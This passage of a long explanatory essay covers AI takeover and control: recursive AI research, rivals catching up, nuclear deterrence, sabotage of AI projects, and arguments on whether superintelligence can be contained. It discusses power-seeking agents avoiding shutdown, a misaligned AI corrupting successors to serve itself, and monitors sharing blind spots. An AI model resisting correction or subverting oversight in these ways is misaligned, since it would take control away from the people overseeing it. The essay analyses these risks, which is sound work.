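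Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, so that progress would keep speeding up without more chips or people. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, they calculate, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, or three fifths of that threshold. They think this gain is rising.

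Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, called the calibration "very loose" when the paper first came out in July (METR (2026)). They had looked for reasons an acceleration might fade and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

METR's later estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before fits with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself. A good research tool can double a company's pace once, and the pace then stays at the new level. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising after allowing for new chips and staff. Even then, they might not be able to tell how far the acceleration would go, because Ord shows that growth rates can rise for a while in several very different futures.

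### How far behind the rivals are

So far, rivals have usually caught up. No model was clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-4 from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus about a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model could get much better at mathematics and programming by reasoning at length before it answered. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched that model about four months later and published both its method and its model. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months. Chan and colleagues cite this estimate as a reason to hope that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the estimate also gives a rough idea of how far China's public models trail.

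The four-month lag in the worked example has not stopped followers from competing. But people still did most of the research during the period these comparisons cover. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, the follower would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

The leader's advantage may also be larger than its public models suggest. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new AI systems internally first, and could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed. A company that expected a decisive lead would have a strong reason to keep its best research AI for itself. Comparisons of public models would then show a close race long after that company had pulled ahead.

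### Theft, copying and people who leave

In the example where r is 2, the leader's software is 19 times better after about a year. A thief who copied all of it would wipe out that software lead in a day, whatever the value of r. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

The thief would still need chips. With a fifth as many as the leader, it could run only a fifth as many AI researchers, and the leader would start to pull away again. Stolen copies would also fall behind quickly when progress is fast. If the leader's software doubles in quality every two weeks, a copy stolen a month ago is about four times worse than the current version. To keep up, a thief would need continuing access to the leader's work, or would have to steal so late that the leader had little time left to use its advantage. Theft would therefore help a rival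 most if the rival had plenty of chips and the leader had poor security, which is close to what Aschenbrenner feared in 2024.

Rivals can also catch up without breaking in. They can read published research, or train their own models on the answers that a leading model gives to customers. Sometimes just knowing that a method works helps a follower skip the dead ends. All of this becomes harder if the leader stops publishing and keeps its best models private.

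Knowledge also spreads when employees leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. As long as a few hundred people understand how to build the best models, competitors can hire some of them. Automated research would weaken this route too, because it might produce new methods that no one at the company fully understood.

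So the ordinary ways of catching up work best while people do the research and companies sell their best models. Rivals would lose much of their access at about the time the feedback loop became strong, leaving theft as their main way to close the gap. How much they could steal would depend on security the leader has to build beforehand.

### How long the leader could stop to check

The leader could also lose its advantage by slowing down. In the example, a rival that keeps going follows the same path four months later, whatever r is. If r is 2 and the leader stops for two months after its seventh doubling, its advantage falls from 19 times to 7 times. If it stops for four months, the rival draws level. Even a leader with far better software therefore has no more than four months to stop for safety checks before its rival catches up.

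It would also have more to check. With r at 2, the last three of the seven doublings take a little over two months in total and bring an eightfold improvement. That is about as long as one of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require.

Such a rule would directly lengthen Ord's generation time. Even if training took no time, a company could complete the loop with new models only four to six times a year. It might still improve its existing models in the meantime, so the rule would need to cover those changes too. If rivals did not have to wait, each wait would shorten the leader's lead by 60 to 90 days, and two waits would erase a four-month lead.

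Ord worries that a fast loop would speed up AI's abilities more than it would speed up safety research or a company's deliberation about what to do next. Larger jumps between models would also give people less chance to see what goes wrong with moderately powerful systems before they face much stronger ones. Christiano's earlier disagreement with Yudkowsky depended on developers having that chance.

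AI systems could also speed up safety research, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But Chan and colleagues warn that people who no longer do the research may lose the skill to find faults in it, and that a misaligned system could corrupt its successors while helping to build them.

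## Could rivals stop the leader by nuclear deterrence or sabotage?

A state whose AI was nineteen times better than anyone else's would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. To dominate those rivals, it would need to destroy their weapons before launch or shoot down nearly all of them in flight. It would also need to reach that point before its rivals attacked its AI project.

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can retaliate after a surprise attack. People who expect dominance think superintelligence could let its owner eliminate every other state's second-strike capability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Their argument depends less on any particular weapon than on how quickly such a state could invent and deploy new ones.

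James Fearon makes the fullest case against this in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint volume from Perry World House and the research organisation RAND.

### Why nobody invades North Korea

Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army to destroy the country's cities. A nuclear missile can fly past the army. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks this matters more than the size of the explosion, because it lets a weak state threaten a strong one with losses that would outweigh any victory. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American pressure has not stopped it from building more. Fearon concludes that neither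 explosive economic growth nor swarms of excellent drones would let the leader in AI conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Unlike in a wrestling match, the weaker side can win if it cares more about the result. A government fighting for its survival would accept a very high risk.

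Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI. He complains that people can argue away any defence by imagining that the AI has one more ability, so he looks for limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. If a general chooses a line of attack by flipping a coin in a private room, even a superintelligence couldn't learn the choice before the order goes out. It would also lack much of the information it needed to predict how a war would go. Fearon allows one large exception, which is an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who control its weapons. In that case, he is "not sure what could be done".

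### Finding every submarine and launcher

Even if better sensors exposed hidden submarines and mobile launchers, as Aschenbrenner expects, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear weapons that can reach the attacker, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that at least one survives is about 95 percent. If the attacker's success rate rises to 99.9 percent, that chance is still about one in four.

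These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But one bad assumption in the plan could make many attempts fail at once, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation to find the mistake. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. A leader would have no good way to check an AI's prediction that the strike would work.

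The defender can also make the search harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air and burying spare weapons. If sensors could see through the oceans, one of Fearon's colleagues suggests, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from all the attacker's sensors into one accurate picture may be too hard for any computer. This doesn't prove that the search would fail, because hard computing problems often have good approximate solutions, but an approximate answer is of limited use to an attacker who can't risk missing three weapons out of 300.

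Fearon gives no timetable for this or any other way of defeating a deterrent. AI could start reanalysing existing sensor data at once, whereas new sensors would take time to build and spread across the oceans. The defender would be in most danger if the existing sensors were enough, because it would have little warning and little time to build decoys.

### Shooting down the missiles

A missile shield could tolerate more failures, since it could try several times to stop each warhead. If 100 warheads are on their way and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting its target, three interceptors per warhead would stop all 100 about nine times out of ten. This again assumes that failures are independent, but a warhead that evades one interceptor will probably evade the next two. Nine decoys for every warhead would raise the number of interceptors needed from 300 to 3,000.

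Aschenbrenner's robot factories might supply thousands of interceptors for every missile. But the defender's rivals could choose weapons that interceptors are bad at stopping, such as hypersonic missiles that change course at random. They could also use weapons that bypass missile defences entirely. Worry about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon adds that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance, just as smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past governments determined to stop them.

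A national shield would probably take longer than any other route, because the leader would have to manufacture and deploy so much hardware. Rivals would see much of this happening, which might provoke them to attack before the shield was good enough to stop their missiles.

### Cutting commanders off from their weapons

An attack on communications could be much faster. It also wouldn't have to succeed separately against each of 300 weapons, because exploiting a single flaw in a shared network might disable many of them together. The leader could look for such flaws in secret and then exploit them all at once, perhaps within hours.

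Nuclear states already keep much of their command network disconnected from other computers, and Fearon thinks they could do this far more rigorously. They could protect radio messages with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper, and set a missile's target before launch so it needed no further instructions. He thinks messages that must reach submarines and mobile launchers by radio or sound are harder to secure, but he would be surprised if nobody could do it.

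Even if an attack on a rival's communications succeeded, its effects would probably be temporary, so the leader would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the rival restored contact. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a similarly temporary attack, in which tiny drones block missile launchers with small explosions. He thinks it would be unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

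The countermeasures could also be dangerous, because a government that fears losing contact with its forces might let a machine decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, lists miscalculation by machines and the loss of human checks on escalation among the risks of putting AI into nuclear systems. It also suggests that the risks may change as people gain experience with AI, but a country rushing to protect its deterrent from a superintelligence would have little time to gain that experience.

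### Drones and factories

The last route is to outproduce everyone else, with the billions of drones Aschenbrenner describes. Fearon objects mostly on organisational grounds. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until people or robots have built the factories, fixed the production problems and worked out how to use the swarm in battle. Each step requires thousands of decisions, and people will disagree about many of them.

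In Aschenbrenner's slower version, the build-up takes a couple of years. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely after it arrived. Robots that build robots could shorten that time, since they would need less cooperation from people. But a rival could threaten to use its nuclear weapons if the drones crossed the border, even if it couldn't match them.

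Fearon is most convincing about a long, visible build-up, which gives the other side time to hide its weapons better and build more. His argument is weaker if the leader moves from a modest advantage to a decisive one within weeks, because most of the countermeasures he describes take time. It also works only against leaders who want to be nearly certain of success. He thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely, partly because few leaders would see enough to gain, but he doesn't rule it out.

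### The plan to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states have a reason to stop the leader whether they expect dominance or extinction. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, no great power could safely let a rival build it alone, whatever the rival promised. If the rival lost control of it, the superintelligence could destroy everyone.

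Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to disable any AI project that seemed about to give its owner a monopoly on superintelligence. Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without people. States would respond in steps:

- They spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
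- They sabotage it secretly, for instance by degrading the training of a model.
- They attack its computers openly over the internet.
- They attack its data centres with conventional weapons.
- They threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could carry out such threats today. The data centres behind leading models are enormous and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable factories.

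The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt the comparison. They point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and that its victim can usually see it coming, knows who sent it, and can be confident of hitting back. They think AI sabotage lacks most of these features.

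Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics are judging MAIM as a form of retaliation. MAD punishes an attack after it happens, while sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. This answers the objection about attribution, but the saboteur must still know when to act and must do enough damage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China or the United States, had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

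### Seeing the threshold in time

AI has been taking over Anthropic's research task by task, and a foreign government would struggle to say which task justified an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", after the tactic of taking so little at a time that no single step provokes a response.

David Abecassis, writing in a personal capacity in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that fully automated research is about the latest point at which anyone could draw the line. If it led to superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals might not notice in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have this step taking months to years. Either speed is possible, since nobody knows how strong the feedback loop will be.

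Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They didn't specify how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But a company that automates another tenth of its research may think it is doing ordinary business, whereas an attacker who blacks out a country knows it has done something drastic.

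States could clarify their limits through talks and let each other inspect data centres. Abecassis finds the inspection proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threats of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a precise threat. It might have to threaten targets outside AI to get the first inspections, which would be much more provocative. Jason Ross Arnold argues more broadly in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the plan's proponents acknowledge.

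A state must also believe the danger is real. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could act too late even with excellent spies.

### What an attack would destroy

Software is easy to copy and restore. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference, and they can return to a version saved before it began. They would also still know how to build the model. Abecassis compares sabotage with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI developers could limit a similar attack by spreading their work over many kinds of computer, or by switching off the power when they noticed it.

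Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed but carried on. He hadn't yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development, though he admits he has seen few.

Delay may be enough to prevent a monopoly, however. If the leader is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, its rival takes the lead, and the former leader then has the same reason to attack the rival's project. Sabotage would preserve a balance only if both sides slowed down or each kept delaying the other. Physical attacks on chips or their factories would cause longer delays than corrupting a model, because companies can't restore a destroyed data centre from a backup.

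Even so, the threat might not persuade anyone to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that gives up its AI project loses much the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote the commentary, answer that the threat would still push states towards safer methods. They add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

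Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of computer security, because rivals need to be able to see into AI projects and disrupt them. But weaker security would also let a thief copy the model and continue the race, as Aschenbrenner and Christiano fear.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Spies and satellites can watch factories and buildings more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and attacks on them would do more lasting damage. But states would then have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

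### Threats that could start a war

According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would have to consider that before attacking an American AI company, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Mueller expects nuclear and conventional forces to deter large attacks on either country's AI industry, but to be much less effective at deterring small, deniable ones. This is a problem for MAIM, because the attacks a state could most safely carry out may be too weak to stop a rival's project, and stronger ones might start a war.

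A state that is losing the AI race might accept the risk. The threat of damage to its own AI industry in return would not deter it much, because it has less to lose. Mueller compares this exchange of damage to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leader's work. Mueller also suggests that China might instead let America go first, steal the results and put them to use faster.

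Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who wrote another chapter in the Perry World House volume, worries about how little time governments would have. The superpowers took years to develop the ideas and hotlines that made the Cold War somewhat stable, but with AI the strategic situation could change in weeks or months. A state that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might strike on incomplete information, even if Fearon was right that the deterrent was safe. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, so two governments could each enter a crisis believing they would win. One of them might already have hostile code in its command systems without knowing it.

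Hendrycks and Khoja say these are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make sabotage less likely to escalate. This is a reasonable defence of talks but a less persuasive defence of threats, because governments that expect attacks on their data centres will prepare to retaliate, and their preparations may look like plans to attack.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives the plan about a 25 percent chance of success. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome in which a major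 war would be most likely. These are one researcher's rough judgements, but they make the dangerous outcome two thirds as likely as the successful one.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) look for ways to reduce that danger without relying on threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whichever country leads and however fast AI advances. A state that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first, though this depends on whether such defences could withstand the breakthrough.

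### How much power a leader could gain anyway

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Many others rely on a nuclear-armed ally, but that ally may be less willing to risk its own cities to defend them than to defend itself. A leader could therefore gain great power over much of the world even if it failed to disarm China or Russia.

Fearon accepts that AI could decide wars over territory that a nuclear state doesn't consider vital. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would usually favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground under fire. But he thinks a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, if it could find every intruder in its own networks and shut down its enemy's networks.

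Delaney argues that a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, though able to defeat China, might still leave it alone, because disempowering it would divert resources from rapid growth at home, sacrifice the gains from trade and perhaps put a few American cities at risk. China would then remain free mainly because conquering it would do the leader more harm than good, and that harm could shrink as the leader's AI improved.

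A nuclear-armed country that lost the race might end up much like North Korea, safe from invasion but with little influence abroad. The leader could offer other countries medicines, machines and protection that nobody else could match, and make access depend on their cooperation. This would fall well short of complete world domination as Bostrom defines it. But a great power's government might still see the loss of its allies and most of its trade as defeat, and fear of that could be enough to start the sabotage.

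## Arguments about whether a less capable party can control a more capable one

A leader that could use a superintelligence to defeat every rival would still have to control it. Some researchers have asked whether a less capable party could control a more capable system under any design. They reason from what one computer program can determine about another, or from what any agent with a goal has reason to do. If these arguments are sound, they also apply to systems that nobody has designed yet.

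### The proof that no test catches every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) claim in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle. They build on a result about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

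The proof takes four steps:

- Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm checker. It reads any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
- Pick any program T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation and does something harmful once T finishes.
- The new program harms people if T finishes, and is harmless if T runs forever.
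- The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. This would work for every T, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. No perfect harm checker can exist.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but it isn't specifically about AI. As CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out, the reasoning goes back to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, even a harmless one such as testing for prime numbers. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world.

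CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, objects that developers need to know about one particular system rather than all possible programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. When Pearson (2016) reported on an early version of the paper, Alfonseca doubted that good design could ensure that a superintelligence "won't ever cause harm to humans". His theorem doesn't prove that good design can't ensure this, though he may be right.

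Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already verify some restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics. They also accept that an approximate checker might have an error rate as small as anyone likes, as long as it isn't zero.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports their critics. Busy beavers are the programs of a given size that do the most work before stopping. No general method can identify them at every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues,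 2025) describes some of the project's checkers, each of which recognises one kind of endless behaviour and may return "unknown". A developer could use a safety checker in the same way and refuse to run anything marked "unknown". However, the five-state programs are tiny compared with an AI model, and the work needed to check programs grows without limit as they get larger.

It may be easier to build a system from parts known to be safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting with components that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. In the simplest design, a judge program inspects every output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. But somebody has to write a judge that recognises bad outputs. The guarantee also fails if the model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, because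 the judge checks each output separately, not their combined effect. A firm limit on the number of steps would make the whole run checkable in principle, but would also limit what the agent could do.

A superintelligence might also rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. He argues that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will stay safe after its next modification. CSER's reply works here too, since developers could allow only changes that they can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such a system would be less general. That loss may be worth accepting, but a rival that allowed unproven changes could move faster.

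### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the control problem has no solution at all. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and that nothing less is enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

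- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it thinks the passenger could use a workout.

People can give foolish or malicious orders, so an obedient system isn't safe. A system that overrules bad orders may be safe, but people no longer control it. Yampolskiy concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

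This tension is real, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. A car that drives to a rest stop is still under control if the passenger can overrule it. Yampolskiy demands complete safety and so ignores the difference between a 1 percent risk and a 50 percent risk, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build something. He complains that nobody has proved the problem solvable, but nobody has proved it unsolvable either. He quotes Christiano as saying that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of how hard it is.

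Another argument he quotes is harder to answer. Even if a developer built an AI and proved it safe, the proof wouldn't stop somebody from copying the program, removing whatever made it safe and spreading the altered version.

### What the theorems about power-seeking prove

Instrumental convergence, in which different aims favour the same means, began as an informal argument. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They imagine an agent that always makes the best possible choices as it moves between a finite number of states, each with some reward. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average reward of 1/2, while one that can choose between two states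 and stay in the better one can expect 2/3.

Turner and colleagues then take any set of rewards and shuffle which state gets which. Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of ten rooms, or be switched off, and all eleven outcomes have different rewards. Being switched off is the best outcome in only one of every eleven shuffles, so in the other ten, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will avoid being switched off. With a thousand rooms, it will do so in 99.9 percent of shuffles. In the same way, they show that most reward functions would favour staying alive in the video game *Pac-Man*, even though most look nothing like the game's actual scoring.

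The proof covers only perfect agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe, and it counts every shuffle of the rewards equally. Developers don't choose rewards at random, so if they train a system to switch off when told, they may get the one shuffle in eleven. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may still be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power would take it away from others.

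The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the formal case is weaker still. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. For example, a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to make that much because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

He considers an agent with randomly chosen desires, which may concern its own actions as well as their results. If it has to choose between calculating more digits of pi and turning humanity into raw material, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When there are more options or several choices in a row, he finds a bias towards actions with predictable results, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. These biases can be small. In one illustration, the agent picks the most predictable of three actions 38 percent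 of the time and the least predictable 29 percent. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

The biases can also conflict. In an online comment, Gallow writes that plans that begin by gaining power are favoured because there are more of them, but disfavoured because their results are harder to predict. He has no idea which effect is larger. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a claim strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.

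The best reply to these critics is that superintelligence is an unusual case. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the convergence argument has limited use for prediction, because people often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, whether more money or more free time gives someone more power depends on what they want to do. But he finds that the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because control over nearly everything helps with nearly any aim.

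The objection that training isn't random could also support either side. Gallow thinks it fair to assume that a system trained for a task will probably want to do it, though he sets the point aside. Training could make a system's aims much safer than random ones, but it could also make them more dangerous, because companies reward systems for finishing long projects despite obstacles, whereas a random desire needn't involve any project. Mathematics can't show which effect is stronger, so researchers have to study trained systems to find out.

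### Corrigibility

A corrigible system is one that doesn't resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. Fixed aims make this difficult. A system whose aim is to plant trees would plant fewer of them if people retrained it to grow crops, so it would have a reason to resist the retraining.

Resistance may not follow from rationality alone, however. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby act irrationally, because once the goal is gone, the agent is no longer failing to pursue anything it wants. One reply, posted on the forum LessWrong, is that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values anyway, because people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. If both sides are right, a corrigible superintelligence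 is possible, but developers would have to aim for it.

To control a superintelligence, humans would need a system that not only obeys the stop command but also keeps the off switch working, does not manipulate the people who might use it, and builds the same disposition into any system it creates.

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong proposed compensating the system for being switched off. If the tree planter assigns 90 points to carrying on and 0 to being switched off, its designers could add 90 points for being switched off, making it indifferent between the two. If they added only 80, it would still resist, and if they added 100, it would try to get itself switched off. Even at exactly 90, it would have no reason to repair a broken switch or to put one in its successor.

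Russell's alternative is a machine that is unsure what people want and so can learn from their objections. Suppose the machine thinks a plan has a 70 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting without asking would do 4 units of net good on average. If it asks a person who misjudges such plans one time in five, and drops the plan if they object, the average rises to 5, so it asks. If a more capable machine is 95 percent sure that its plan is good, acting without asking averages 9 units and asking the same person averages only 7.5, so it does not ask.

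The machine would therefore lose its reason to defer as it came to understand people's wishes better than they did. That might be fine if its understanding was correct, but if it was wrong about what people wanted and sure that it was right, it would ignore them when they most needed to stop it. Yampolskiy quotes Russell as saying that making AI safe enough to proceed "seems to be feasible but not easy".

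### Using each generation of AI to align the next

Optimists mostly hope that people won't have to solve all this by themselves. Like Aschenbrenner, they would use each generation of AI to help align the next. For trust to pass up the chain, several things must be true at every step:

- The current system really tries to help, even with work that people can't check.
- It is good enough at alignment research to shape and judge a system more capable than itself.
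- People can confirm both of these before they rely on it.
- The new system will take the same care over its own successor.

People might be able to supervise an AI more capable than themselves, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, nobody could inspect 181 million busy beaver candidates by hand, but a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, has verified the result. If an AI could prove that the successor it designed was safe, people could check the proof with a simple program. But they would first have to state exactly what "safe" means, which is the same problem as writing Melo's judge. Without a proof, they would have to rely on experiments and the AI's own explanations, and this kind of supervision gets harder as the capability gap widens.

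Gumbau Mezquita argues that any AI able to audit a general AI is itself a general AI, and so needs an auditor too. A chain of such auditors can therefore never provide certainty, but it might still be reliable enough. If each of ten steps has a 99 percent chance of working, the whole chain has about a 90 percent chance, but if each step has a 90 percent chance, the chain has only about a 35 percent chance. Both figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. The table shows results under other assumptions.

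| Chance that each of ten steps works | Other assumptions | Chance that the whole chain works |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Independent failures, no repair | 90% |
| 90% | Independent failures, no repair | 35% |
| 90% | All steps work or fail together, no repair | 90% |
| 90% | Independent failures, people repair half of them | 60% |
| 90% | Independent failures, people repair nine in ten | 90% |
| 99% at first, falling one point per step to 90% | Independent failures, no repair | 57% |

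Shared causes of failure can reduce the overall risk. If developers use one method throughout, and it has a 10 percent chance of being fundamentally flawed, they take that risk once, instead of ten times with ten different methods. But shared causes also make checks much less useful. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of failures will together miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if they have the same blind spot.

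Repairing failures makes the biggest difference, provided people notice them in time. A misaligned system could corrupt its successors, so people might have only a generation or so of systems in which to catch it. After that, the chance of repair could be close to zero, and further steps wouldn't raise it.

Developers could also take fewer steps. A chain of three needs only about 96.5 percent reliability per step to reach 90 percent overall, but each step would have to bridge a much larger gap. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and a small change in them is enough to make a reasonable plan reckless.

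Yampolskiy quotes a writer who points out that an AI that builds a more powerful AI has its own control problem. If its aims differ from its developers', it might refuse to build a successor it couldn't control, which would slow AI development. It might also solve the problem, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027* when it designs Agent-5 to serve it. Alignment research by AI would then have succeeded in aligning the successor with the AI that built it, rather than with the developers.

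### What the analogies support

People often point out that the less capable sometimes control the more capable. A baby can get its parents out of bed at three in the morning, although they are far stronger and cleverer. This shows that shared aims can lead a more capable party to serve a less capable one. But the baby relies on care that evolution gave its parents, and AI developers would have to create similar care in an AI themselves. The baby also can't dismiss its parents or overrule them about anything important. If a superintelligence treated people as parents treat a baby, people might be well looked after, but they wouldn't be in control.

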